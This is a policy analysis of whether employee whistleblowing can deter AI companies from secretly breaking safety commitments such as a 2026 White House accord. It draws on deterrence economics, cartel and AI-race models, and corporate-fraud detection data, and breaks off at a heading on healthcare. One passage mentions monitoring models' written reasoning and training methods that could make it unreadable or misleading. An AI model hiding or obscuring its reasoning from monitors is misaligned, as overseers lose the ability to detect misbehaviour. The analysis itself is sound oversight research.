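# How often employees expose corporate wrongdoing, and whether that deters AI companies from breaking safety commitments

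## The question and the commitments at stake

Companies that build advanced AI have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to let outsiders check their controls, and in some cases to hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce. Most of the work behind these safety promises happens on private computers and under confidentiality agreements, so a company could break a promise without outsiders noticing. Some of its employees would notice, so people who work on AI policy often propose employees as a check.

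If an AI company secretly breaks a safety commitment, how likely is an employee to expose it, and would that happen soon enough to matter? Here, a *breach* is a company's secret failure to do what it committed to do. Roughly speaking, a company has a selfish reason to avoid a breach only if it expects to lose more from exposure than it gains in the meantime, so both the chance of exposure and the delay matter. AI companies haven't been making safety promises long enough for their own record to answer the question. Most of the evidence comes from other corporate wrongdoing, mainly fraud, and how well it applies to AI companies depends on what they promised and who inside them would know of a breach.

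### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent current promise in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Here "super intelligence" just means AI, because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), although the term usually means AI far beyond human ability.

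Trump posted the document on his social media site, Truth Social. It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Its own heading, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it contains the sentence "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable models of the day):

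1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
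3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. That may matter because the present wording is loose. An employee who thinks the company's controls are weak would struggle to show that they are not "robust", the word in the text. It would be much easier to show that the company never hired an external auditor.

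None of the four commitments carries a penalty or gives an outside body the job of enforcing it. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start". Some outside experts were doubtful, including Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

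On the day of the signing Trump also promised to name an overseer and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will head it. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, counts four leaders and notes that the force has no statutory authority, so it presumably cannot fine anybody. The Federal Trade Commission, however, has long had the power to act against companies that deceive the public, and it could use that power against a signatory that claimed to have held an audit when it had not. But that risk comes from ordinary consumer law and would exist without the accord.

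The *sanction* for breaching the accord, meaning everything a company loses because it was caught, would consist mostly of consequences the accord doesn't mention: customers and investors leaving, rivals no longer keeping their own promises, and Congress deciding to legislate after all. All of these depend on the breach becoming public, and the accord does little to make that happen. The reports it calls for go to the company's own board, so an internal team, an auditor and several directors could all learn of a breach without anybody outside hearing of it. None of the four commitments gives staff a route to a regulator or to the other signatories.

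### Other commitments

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. In May 2024 sixteen companies, among them Google DeepMind, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, pledged to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, on the strongest part of that pledge, which was that in the extreme the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its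 risks. That promise would cost the most to keep, so it is probably the one a company would be most tempted to break.

Another current commitment is harder to assess because the government has not published it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House in early August to clear up confusion over the rules. A month later, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release the text. Journalists and rivals cannot recognise a breach of terms they have never seen, so only the government and employees who know the terms can do so.

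OpenAI has made promises to officials with more legal power over it. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, they obtained 20 concessions in return. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. But whether directors had breached this requirement would depend on their reasons for voting as they did, and very few people could testify to those.

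All of these are promises that companies made to governments or that a government arranged. Companies can also make commitments to one another. Mikita Balesni, an AI safety researcher, says he worked on one about keeping AI reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer, and people or other software can check those steps for signs of misbehavior. Some training methods could make the steps unreadable or misleading. A company that used one of these methods to improve performance would go against the purpose of such a commitment, and the people who ran the training would be the first to know.

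### Three example breaches

Whether staff could expose a breach depends a good deal on the kind of breach. To recognise one, an employee has to know both what the company did and what it had promised, and many may know only what it did.

**Skipping a promised evaluation.** Suppose a company has promised to test every new frontier model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. With a rival about to release a strong model, the company ships its own without running the test. The evaluation team would know, as would the manager who cleared the release and whoever wrote the safety report that should have contained the result. Under the accord, the internal team that checks the controls ought to find out too. Almost everyone else at the company would assume the test had been run. An employee who wanted to report the breach would also have little to show a reporter or regulator,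 because a skipped test leaves no file, and managers can say that they had only postponed it or that last year's test was good enough.

**Running a larger training run than agreed.** The accord does not limit the size of training runs, so this would be a breach only under a stricter pact that does not yet exist. Such a pact is plausible. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new public movement, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow down AI, and a cap on the computation used to train a single model would be a natural term of that agreement. Many people would know the basic facts, because the researchers who design the run, the engineers who keep the computers going and the finance staff who pay for them all see some part of its size. A company could try to hide the total by splitting the run into pieces or giving part of it another name, and then only the few people who saw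 all the pieces could add them up. Of these examples, this is the one outsiders have the best chance of detecting, since the suppliers of chips and electricity keep their own records.

**Misreporting a test result.** The company tests a model on a dangerous task, the model does alarmingly well, and the company reports a lower score to its auditor or the government. The people who ran the test may not know what was reported, and the people who wrote the report may not know the real score. Only someone who has seen both scores can tell that they differ, and that might be two or three people. Even they may mistake a false figure for a cautious judgment, because scores depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability and which attempts they counted. However, this breach leaves two documents that contradict each other, which are better evidence than a missing document.

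The oversized training run thus has the most witnesses of the three examples. The other two might have only a small team of witnesses, who all know who else could have talked.

### Employee share, detection probability and employee detection probability

Statements such as "employees uncover 40% of fraud" are easy to misread because three different quantities are easily confused. In an invented example, companies commit 100 breaches, of which only 30 ever come to light. Employees expose 12 of those 30, and journalists, auditors, regulators and rivals expose the other 18.

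The *detection probability* is the chance that a given act of wrongdoing is exposed by anyone at all, here 30 in 100, or 30%. The *employee share* is the fraction of exposed cases that employees brought to light, here 12 in 30, or 40%. The *employee detection probability* is the chance that an employee exposes a given act of wrongdoing, here 12 in 100, or 12%. The three fit together as follows:

employee detection probability ≈ detection probability × employee share

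0.12 = 0.30 × 0.40

Treating the 40% as the chance that staff will expose a breach overstates that chance more than threefold. People may make this mistake because the employee share is the easiest of the three quantities to measure. It requires only a list of the cases that came to light and who revealed each one. The detection probability requires an estimate of the cases that never came to light, which cannot be listed.

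The employee share can rise while a company's chance of being caught falls. Suppose that journalists and auditors lose interest and expose only 3 breaches where they used to expose 18, while employees still expose 12. Employees are no better a safeguard than before, but their share doubles from 40% to 80%, and a company in breach is half as likely to be caught.

The equation is only approximate because it is often unclear who exposed a case. If an engineer tips off a newspaper that then spends six months proving the story, a researcher may credit either of them. The employee detection probability also does not measure how much detection would fall without employees, because outsiders would eventually find a few of those 12 breaches even if all staff kept silent.

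All three quantities also need a time limit, because a 12% chance of exposure at some point may mean a much smaller chance within the first year. The time from the start of wrongdoing to its exposure is the *detection lag*. A year is a long time for a skipped evaluation, because by then the untested model has been in use for months and the company may have replaced it.

### Fraud by the firm and fraud against the firm

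Research on fraud covers two kinds of wrongdoing. *Fraud against the firm* harms the employer, as when a cashier steals from the till or a purchasing manager takes bribes from a supplier. *Fraud by the firm* is committed on the company's behalf, as when it misleads investors with false accounts or bills the government for work that nobody did.

A company that is the victim of fraud wants its employees to report it, and may well run a telephone line for such tips. But if the fraud benefits the company, it gains as long as nobody talks. The employee's superiors may have ordered the fraud, an internal report may reach the person responsible, and colleagues who own shares stand to lose money if the news gets out. There is little reason to expect employees to report both kinds of fraud equally often, so figures for one should not be used to estimate the other without justification.

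A breach of an AI safety commitment looks much more like fraud by the firm. In all three examples the company benefits, through an earlier release, a stronger model or a cleaner report, and somebody with authority has to approve the breach or at least ignore it. A researcher might, however, invent a test result to meet a deadline without telling any manager, in which case the company is a victim too and would want to know. The accord's internal team and external auditor seem well suited to that case. They are a weaker safeguard against a chief executive who has decided to break the commitment, though a board committee could help if it is truly independent.

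Breaking a safety commitment also differs from fraud by the firm. False accounts are a crime, investors who lose money because of them want it back, and the person who reports them can sometimes claim a legal reward. A company that skips a test it had volunteered to run may have broken no law and may not have harmed anyone yet. An employee who witnesses this therefore has less protection and less to gain from reporting it than the typical witness to accounting fraud. Stronger personal motivation may make up for this, since many people who work on AI safety took the job because they worry about what the technology could do, and they may care more about a skipped test than an accountant does about a misstated profit.

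## When the risk of exposure makes a breach unprofitable

Economists have studied for decades how offenders, mostly thieves, tax evaders and price-fixing cartels, weigh a gain against the risk of exposure. Their formulas show how likely exposure must be to make a secret breach unprofitable.

### A single breach with one chance of exposure

The usual starting point is a model from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). It proposes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders have ordinary motives but face unusual gains and losses. This is a fairly natural way to think about a company, though it may be a strange way to think about murder.

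Call the company's gain from the breach G, the detection probability p and the sanction S. On average, exposure costs the company p × S. If the company cares only about the average outcome, which economists call being *risk neutral*, the threat of exposure deters it when

p × S > G

If a breach is worth $100 million and has a 10% chance of exposure, the sanction must therefore exceed $1 billion to make it unprofitable. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, apply the same test to US income tax. In 1995 the authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns, and a taxpayer who had wrongly underpaid ordinarily owed the missing tax plus 20%. On average, a taxpayer could expect to pay about two cents in back tax and penalties for each dollar underpaid. Polinsky and Shavell remark that one would predict a lot of tax avoidance as a result.

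The value of p that matters is the managers' own estimate of the risk of exposure, so a real risk that they underestimate won't deter them. S has to be an average over everything that might follow exposure, including the possibility that the public loses interest within a week. That possibility deserves some weight for the White House accord, which carries no penalty of its own.

In Becker's version, the offender keeps the gain even after conviction, like a burglar who has already spent the money, so the sanction has to exceed G/p to deter the offense. But exposure may destroy the gain, for instance if a regulator learns a model's true test score and takes the model off the market. The company then keeps G only if the breach stays hidden, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the sanction has to exceed only G(1 − p)/p.

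These two thresholds always differ by G. When p is 50%, taking away the gain halves the necessary sanction, from 2G to G. When p is 10%, it lowers the sanction only from 10G to 9G, so confiscation does little where exposure is unlikely. Full confiscation may also be impossible. A company that trained a larger model than its pact allowed can delete the model, but its researchers will remember what they learned from it.

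Employees who expose breaches raise p, the probability of detection. In the invented example of 100 breaches, outsiders exposed 18 and employees another 12, so p is 30%. At that probability, a sanction above about 3.3G deters a company that would keep its gain even if caught. If every employee kept silent and outsiders found none of those 12 cases, p would fall to 18% and the sanction would have to exceed about 5.6G.

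### Why a huge penalty cannot always replace likely exposure

Only the product of p and S matters to a risk-neutral company. A 1% chance of losing 100G deters it as well as a 50% chance of losing 2G. Becker pointed out that the first option is much cheaper for a government, because catching offenders takes police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. He thought this was a promising explanation for the harsh punishments and low conviction rates of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. An AI pact could similarly set a ruinous penalty instead of protecting whistleblowers.

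The most obvious problem with relying on larger fines is that a company can't lose more than it has. Polinsky and Shavell show that, for a given probability p of being fined, the ideal fine for a risk-neutral offender is the harm divided by p. If the offender owns less than that, the best available fine takes everything and still deters too little. If an AI company is worth $50 billion and p is 2%, even a penalty that wipes it out costs it only $1 billion on average, so any breach worth more than that is profitable. A start-up that will fail anyway unless it catches up with its rivals has even less to lose. A large enough disaster would make any AI company *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay what a court awards.

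A pact can reduce this problem by punishing the breach itself, without waiting for a disaster. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. If the authorities always find the firm liable, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine after a rupture, and the firm is more likely to be able to pay it. But the smaller fine requires somebody to find out about the tank while it is still intact, which is usually harder than noticing a rupture. Similarly, an insider may be the only person who could report a skipped evaluation that has not yet done any harm.

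The relative effects of p and S also depend on attitudes to risk. Raising p by some percentage and cutting S by the same percentage leaves the average loss unchanged, but Becker showed that it increases deterrence for people who like risk and reduces it for people who dislike risk. He took the common observation that certainty deters better than severity as a sign that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. It is unclear how AI companies regard risk. Diversified investors are probably close to neutral, but founders who expect their company either to dominate the industry or to fail may seek risk, and a large penalty with a small chance of exposure would then be a poor deterrent for them.

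A higher penalty can even lower p. Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that juries convict less readily when the punishment is severe and that offenders try harder to avoid detection. Employees may also become less willing to report. An engineer who expects a disclosure to bankrupt the company and put a few thousand colleagues out of work has one more reason to stay quiet.

Actual sanctions on companies are far below the theoretical limit. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged only 33% of the harm they caused. That estimate left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the true figure must be higher. But with a detection probability of 30%, the ideal fine would be more than 300% of the harm.

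### How the speed of exposure changes the calculation

The analysis so far considers whether a breach is exposed, but not when. In practice, a company benefits from a breach gradually. If it keeps the breach hidden long enough, it may also get a larger reward at the end, such as reaching the market first with a much stronger model.

Let g be the company's gain per month while the breach lasts, and V the prize it wins if the breach stays hidden for T months. Let h be the *hazard rate*, the chance per month that a breach which is still secret comes to light. At a hazard rate of 0.02, about 2% of surviving secrets come out each month, and the average wait would be 50 months if nothing cut it short. The break-even sanction, above which the breach loses money on average, follows in a few steps:

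1. The chance that the breach is still hidden after T months is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. For h = 0.02 and T = 12 it is 79%.
2. The company collects g each month until exposure or until month T, whichever comes first. On average that is (1 − e^(−hT))/h months, or 10.7 in the example.
3. Its average gain is therefore g(1 − e^(−hT))/h from the monthly income plus V × e^(−hT) from the prize.
4. It suffers the sanction only if exposure comes within the T months, so its average loss is S(1 − e^(−hT)).

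Setting the average loss equal to the average gain and dividing both sides by (1 − e^(−hT)) gives

S = g/h + V/(e^(hT) − 1)

Each term corresponds to one of the two rules for a single breach. The first, g/h, corresponds to G/p because the company keeps its monthly income even if the breach is exposed later. The second corresponds to G(1 − p)/p because the company loses the prize if the breach is exposed. It equals V times the chance of staying hidden, divided by the chance of exposure.

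With invented values of $1 million a month for g and $100 million for V, the break-even sanctions in millions of dollars are:

| Hazard rate per month | Prize after 6 months | Prize after 12 months | Prize after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,717 | 884 | 469 |
| 0.02 | 834 | 419 | 212 |
| 0.05 | 306 | 142 | 63 |

Most of the sanction needed to deter a breach is needed to offset the prize, and the amount depends heavily on how soon the company can win that prize. At a hazard rate of 0.02, a $300 million sanction is more than enough if the company must hide the breach for two years to win, but far too little if it must hide it for only one.

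The table also shows that doubling the hazard rate does more to make a breach unprofitable than doubling the sanction. With a 12-month prize, raising the hazard rate from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the break-even figure by slightly more than half, from 884 to 419, because faster exposure also makes the company more likely to lose the prize. *Time and Punishment* (Davis, 1988) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which criminals choose how often to offend and offending more often shortens the expected time until detection. In that model, raising the probability of detection is more likely to deter than a comparable increase in penalties, whatever the criminal's attitude to risk.

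The threat of a whistleblower deters a company most before a breach begins, because deterrence gets harder as the payoff gets closer. Suppose a company has already hidden its breach for 10 of the 12 months, at a hazard rate of 0.02. Even if stopping now would end its risk, it would take a sanction of about $2.5 billion to make stopping the better choice, compared with $419 million to keep it from starting. If the breach can still be exposed after the company stops, the company has even less reason to stop.

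The formula ignores discounting, which means valuing money less the later it arrives. Discounting lowers the break-even sanction a little, because the prize always comes later than exposure would have. For a company that discounts the future by 1% a month, the break-even sanction is about $396 million instead of $419 million. This assumes that the sanction follows exposure at once. A fine that arrives after five years of litigation would weigh less in the company's decision.

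### When the sanction is the end of the pact

When companies make a safety pact with no regulator behind it, the main sanction for breaking it may be that the others stop keeping their promises too. Price-fixing firms face a similar threat. Each is tempted to undercut the rest but holds back because it expects a price war to follow. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, gives two conditions for such a threat to work. Retaliation has to hurt the cheat enough, and it has to be in the interest of the firms that retaliate. A safety pact may not meet the second condition. Rivals may be willing to drop their precautions because they would gain speed, but a rival that sincerely fears an accident would also be harming itself.

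Suppose two companies each choose, every period, whether to comply with a pact or breach it. A company earns b = 5 that period if it breaches while the other complies, c = 3 if both comply, and n = 1 if the pact has ended and neither complies. The discount factor is d = 0.9, so a payoff one period away is worth 0.9 times as much as the same payoff today.

If exposure always takes k periods, a company that breaches earns 5 for k periods and then 1 for ever, instead of a steady 3. In the discounted total, the first k periods carry a share 1 − d^k of the weight, and all later periods together carry d^k. Complying is at least as good as breaching when

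d^k ≥ (b − c)/(b − n)

The right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the pact holds only if the detection lag is six periods or less.

Now suppose instead that exposure has the same chance q in every period, so that q is the hazard rate per period. One more period of breach brings the company an extra b − c = 2. If it comes to light, the company loses c − n = 2 in every period from the next one on, which is worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18 today. The breach doesn't pay if q × 18 is at least 2, so q has to be at least 0.11. In general,

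q ≥ (1 − d)(b − c)/(d(c − n))

With q at 0.11, the pact holds even though exposure takes nine periods on average, whereas a fixed lag can be no longer than six. Random timing helps because some breaches come to light almost immediately, and early punishment counts for more in the total. This is mildly good news for employees as a safeguard, because nobody can predict when one of them will talk.

What these numbers mean in practice depends on the length of a period. If a payoff takes a year to lose a tenth of its value to the company, the pact can survive up to six years of secrecy, but if managers are so impatient that it takes only a month, the limit is six months.

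The example also assumes only two companies, which favours the pact. In the simplest cartel that Ivaldi and colleagues analyse, a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market. The critical ratio is one minus one divided by the number of firms, which is again 0.5 for two firms but 0.83 for six. With the same discount factor, six firms could tolerate a lag of only one period. A company that skips a safety test doesn't capture all of its rivals' customers, so a safety pact among six is probably less fragile than that. But a pact still seems harder to sustain with more members, because each has more rivals to overtake.

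Rare, large opportunities also weaken a pact. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among manufacturers. With fewer and larger auctions, each bidder had more to gain by undercutting the others, who had to wait longer to retaliate. An AI company that releases an important model once or twice a year is in a similar position.

Cooperation doesn't require prompt news, however. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) considers players who learn about each other's conduct only after random delays. If no delay exceeds some known limit, the players can treat the game as several separate games played in turn, and in each round respond only to events old enough for everyone to have heard of them. Waiting has the same effect as a lower discount factor, so sufficiently patient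 players can still cooperate. Under stricter assumptions, the paper extends this result to news that may never arrive. In the model, each piece of news comes with the date of the conduct. A former employee's account can therefore support a pact even two years after the event, if it establishes what the company did and when.

### False alarms

All of this assumes that the other companies can tell a breach from an innocent event. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. In a simple version that Ivaldi and colleagues work through, each of two firms sees only its own sales. A firm that sells nothing therefore cannot tell whether its rival secretly undercut it or demand happened to collapse that period.

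If the firms excused failures caused by bad luck, each would cheat and blame the market. They therefore have to start a price war after every failure, whatever the cause, and make it long enough to deter cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, price wars of two periods are enough if demand collapses in 10% of periods. If it collapses in 40%, they have to last eight periods, and the firms spend about three quarters of the time in price wars even though neither ever cheats. Above roughly 44%, no price war is long enough to deter cheating, so the cartel cannot work.

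Rivals in an AI pact would face much the same problem. When a company suddenly releases a far better model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it had a good idea or broke the limit on training runs. An employee with documents can show which it was, which makes inside evidence valuable beyond its effect on p. But an employee can be honestly mistaken, for instance about whether a low test score was false or merely cautious. If rivals drop their own commitments after every accusation, a few mistaken accusations could do as much damage as a real breach, but a company can breach and deny it if rivals always wait for proof.

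### Races that the breach wins outright

The threat of retaliation also deters less when one firm may soon drive the other out of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an industry in which, with some probability each period, one firm makes an innovation drastic enough to do this. Future profits then count for less, as if the discount factor were multiplied by the chance that no such innovation occurs. With a 20% chance per period, the 0.9 in the worked example becomes 0.72. The tolerable lag falls from six periods to two, and the necessary chance of exposure per period rises from 0.11 to 0.39.

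In AI, unlike in that calculation, a breach might make the innovation more likely, since skipping precautions saves time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. How much safety a team will give up depends on its *enmity* towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

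For two teams with an enmity of one, and with capability varying over the same range as safety, the model's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when neither team knows how capable anyone is. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two such teams reduces the risk to zero. These figures show how strongly the pressure to cut corners depends on how bad a team thinks losing would be, though they shouldn't be read as forecasts.

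The race has no second round, so by the time anyone could retaliate against the team that cut its precautions, that team has won or everybody has suffered the disaster. In the repeated game, this is like replacing the punishment payoff of 1 with whatever the winner earns. If that exceeds the 3 that a company gets by complying, the breach is profitable however quickly it is exposed afterwards. Exposure could still deter a breach if it came before the finish, early enough for somebody to stop the project. So could a sanction that doesn't depend on the rivals, such as prison for executives, if the government can still impose it on the winner. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and add that such coordination might let teams agree on more safety than the race would otherwise produce.

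The model's least expected result is that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's. The model doesn't include reports about who is cutting corners, so this result is not an argument against exposing a breach. But a leak can easily reveal both a breach and a company's capability. An employee who proves that a company hid an alarming test result also tells its rivals how strong its AI is. To expose the breach without speeding up the race, the employee would have to show the two conflicting scores privately to an outsider whom all the companies trust.

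## Records of detected fraud: the share employees brought to light

The best-known count of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010). It examines frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, a period that covers Enron and WorldCom, and identifies who first exposed each one. Employees were first in 12% of all cases, or 17% excluding those that the company's own management or board revealed. Both figures are shares of detected frauds, so they don't measure how likely a fraud is to be exposed. They also depend heavily on which cases the study included and whom it credited. The October 2009 draft (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) explains both choices.

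### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 alleged frauds

The raw material was a list of class actions, in which shareholders jointly sue a company that they say misled them. American law firms file one almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a fraud big enough to move the price is unlikely to be missing from the list. The bigger problem is that the list includes many suits with little behind them. Dyck and colleagues cut it down in four steps:

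1. They kept only alleged frauds that ended after Congress passed a 1995 law meant to discourage frivolous suits.
2. Of the 2,171 suits filed between 1996 and 2004, they kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. That left 501.
3. They dropped suits that judges dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and a few special types, such as suits over how banks handed out shares in new listings. That left 230.
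4. They read up on the rest and removed 14 in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements.

The remaining 216 cases are only alleged frauds. Nearly all such cases settle without an admission, partly because directors' insurance doesn't pay out once a court finds fraud, so some of the 216 may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes. This has little bearing on who exposes wrongdoing. A more important limitation is that every case on the list hurt shareholders. If an AI company skipped a safety test and a newspaper found out, the share price might hardly move, and the case would never appear in a sample like this one.

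### Who gets the credit

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles, covering the period from three months before the alleged fraud began until the settlement. They credited whoever started the exposure, often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, who is known as the whistleblower, because its reporting came first and the scandal was already becoming public when she became known.

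Because this rule leaves room for judgment, a law student and at least one of the professors coded each case separately. A year later, the professors recoded every case without looking at the earlier answers. They also checked their dates against share prices. Shares fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the chosen date, so the professors had usually found the moment when investors learned something important.

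Short sellers borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, so they gain from spreading bad news but have good reasons not to admit that they are the source. The researchers therefore credited short sellers with exposing a fraud if short selling in the three months before it came out was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. Ten of the 17 extra cases had previously been credited to management or the board, whose total fell from 74 to 64. The draft puts that group's share at 34% of cases in one place and 30% in another because only the second figure includes this correction.

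Employees who secretly tip off a reporter have at least as much to hide as short sellers do, but they leave no trace in market data, so nobody could make a similar correction for them.

### The counts

After the correction for short sellers, the 216 cases divide as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 not revealed by management or the board | Share of all 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
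| Employees | 26 | 17% | 12% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 10% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 10% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 5% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 3% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 2% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |
| The company's management or board | 64 | – | 30% |

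The employee share has to cover the same cases as the detection probability used with it. If that probability includes frauds that the company disclosed itself, the matching share is 12%. The 17% that people usually quote is the employee share of frauds exposed by someone other than the company. That may be closer to the situation of a chief executive who has ordered a breach and doesn't intend to announce it. But managers get replaced, and Dyck and colleagues found that the vast majority of the 64 cases companies disclosed themselves followed a change of management or a financial crisis.

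The 17% figure is fairly stable across methods. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), put the share at 19%. In the 112 cases with the clearest evidence about who came first, employees account for 19%, and if one weights each case by the fines and settlements that followed, they account for 17%. The same weighting raises the media's share from 13% to 24%, because journalists go after the biggest scandals. But only 26 of the 152 cases are employee cases, and if one treats the 152 as a random sample, that count is compatible with a true share from about 12% to 24%.

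Many of the others who detect fraud would be of little use in catching a broken safety commitment. Short sellers, analysts, shareholders and their law firms exposed 53 of the 152 cases, mostly by watching a company's finances, which won't show that it skipped a test for biological weapons risk. Without those 53 cases, employees would account for 26 of the remaining 99, or 26%, so a high employee share at AI companies could just mean that few other people are looking.

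Auditors have a direct counterpart in the White House accord, which requires an external auditor or evaluator. Although auditors had access to the books, they exposed only 16 of the frauds. Half of those who did so lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors of fraudulent companies who did not raise the alarm. Dyck and colleagues found no clear sign that whistleblowing auditors made up for the lost clients by winning new business.

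The share of detected frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which Congress passed in response to the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The act gave independent directors the choice of auditor and banned auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. Several other things changed at about the same time, including the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, so it is hard to say what caused the increase. Still, an AI company that wants effective external evaluation would do well not to let the managers under evaluation choose the evaluator.

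### Hidden tips, quiet fixes and undiscovered frauds

The count probably understates the employees' share. Dyck and colleagues credited a newspaper only if its story cited no other source, not even an anonymous employee, but a reporter can protect a source by not mentioning one. They acknowledge that this biases their result against employees. They also note that most of the newspaper and magazine cases came from a few prestigious publications, and one possible explanation they offer is that insiders take their secrets to those publications.

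Employees may also have prompted some of the 64 disclosures credited to management or the board. For example, an accountant's report of a false entry to the board could lead to a press release six months later. The researchers credited the whistleblower if they could see that the threat of exposure had forced the company to disclose the fraud, but news articles don't always show this.

Suppose, purely as a guess, that employees secretly started half of the 20 media cases and a quarter of the 64 internal ones. Their total would double from 26 to 52, and their share of all 216 cases would rise from 12% to 24%.

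Other errors overstate the employee share, because "employee" covers some people whom no one has in mind when proposing staff as a check on AI companies. One is Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecoms company ICG, who made the company disclose its problems and then resigned. At America West and Union Pacific, the credit goes to unionized workers or their union, who apparently wanted better working conditions. Without these three cases, the shares would be 15% and 11%. Quite a few of the others were senior finance staff, such as a corporate controller, an assistant treasurer and two chief financial officers (one of them at division level). That makes sense for accounting fraud, since they see the accounts. Their equivalents at an AI company would be the people who run the evaluations and the training.

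Some frauds never enter the sample because an employee stops them early. Employees may do a lot of good this way, but the figures don't measure it.

The records also omit frauds that nobody discovers, so employees expose a smaller share of all frauds than of detected ones. If only about one fraud in three comes to light, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in later work, an employee share of 12% to 24% means that employees expose 4% to 8% of all frauds.

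### Healthcare and the effect of rewards

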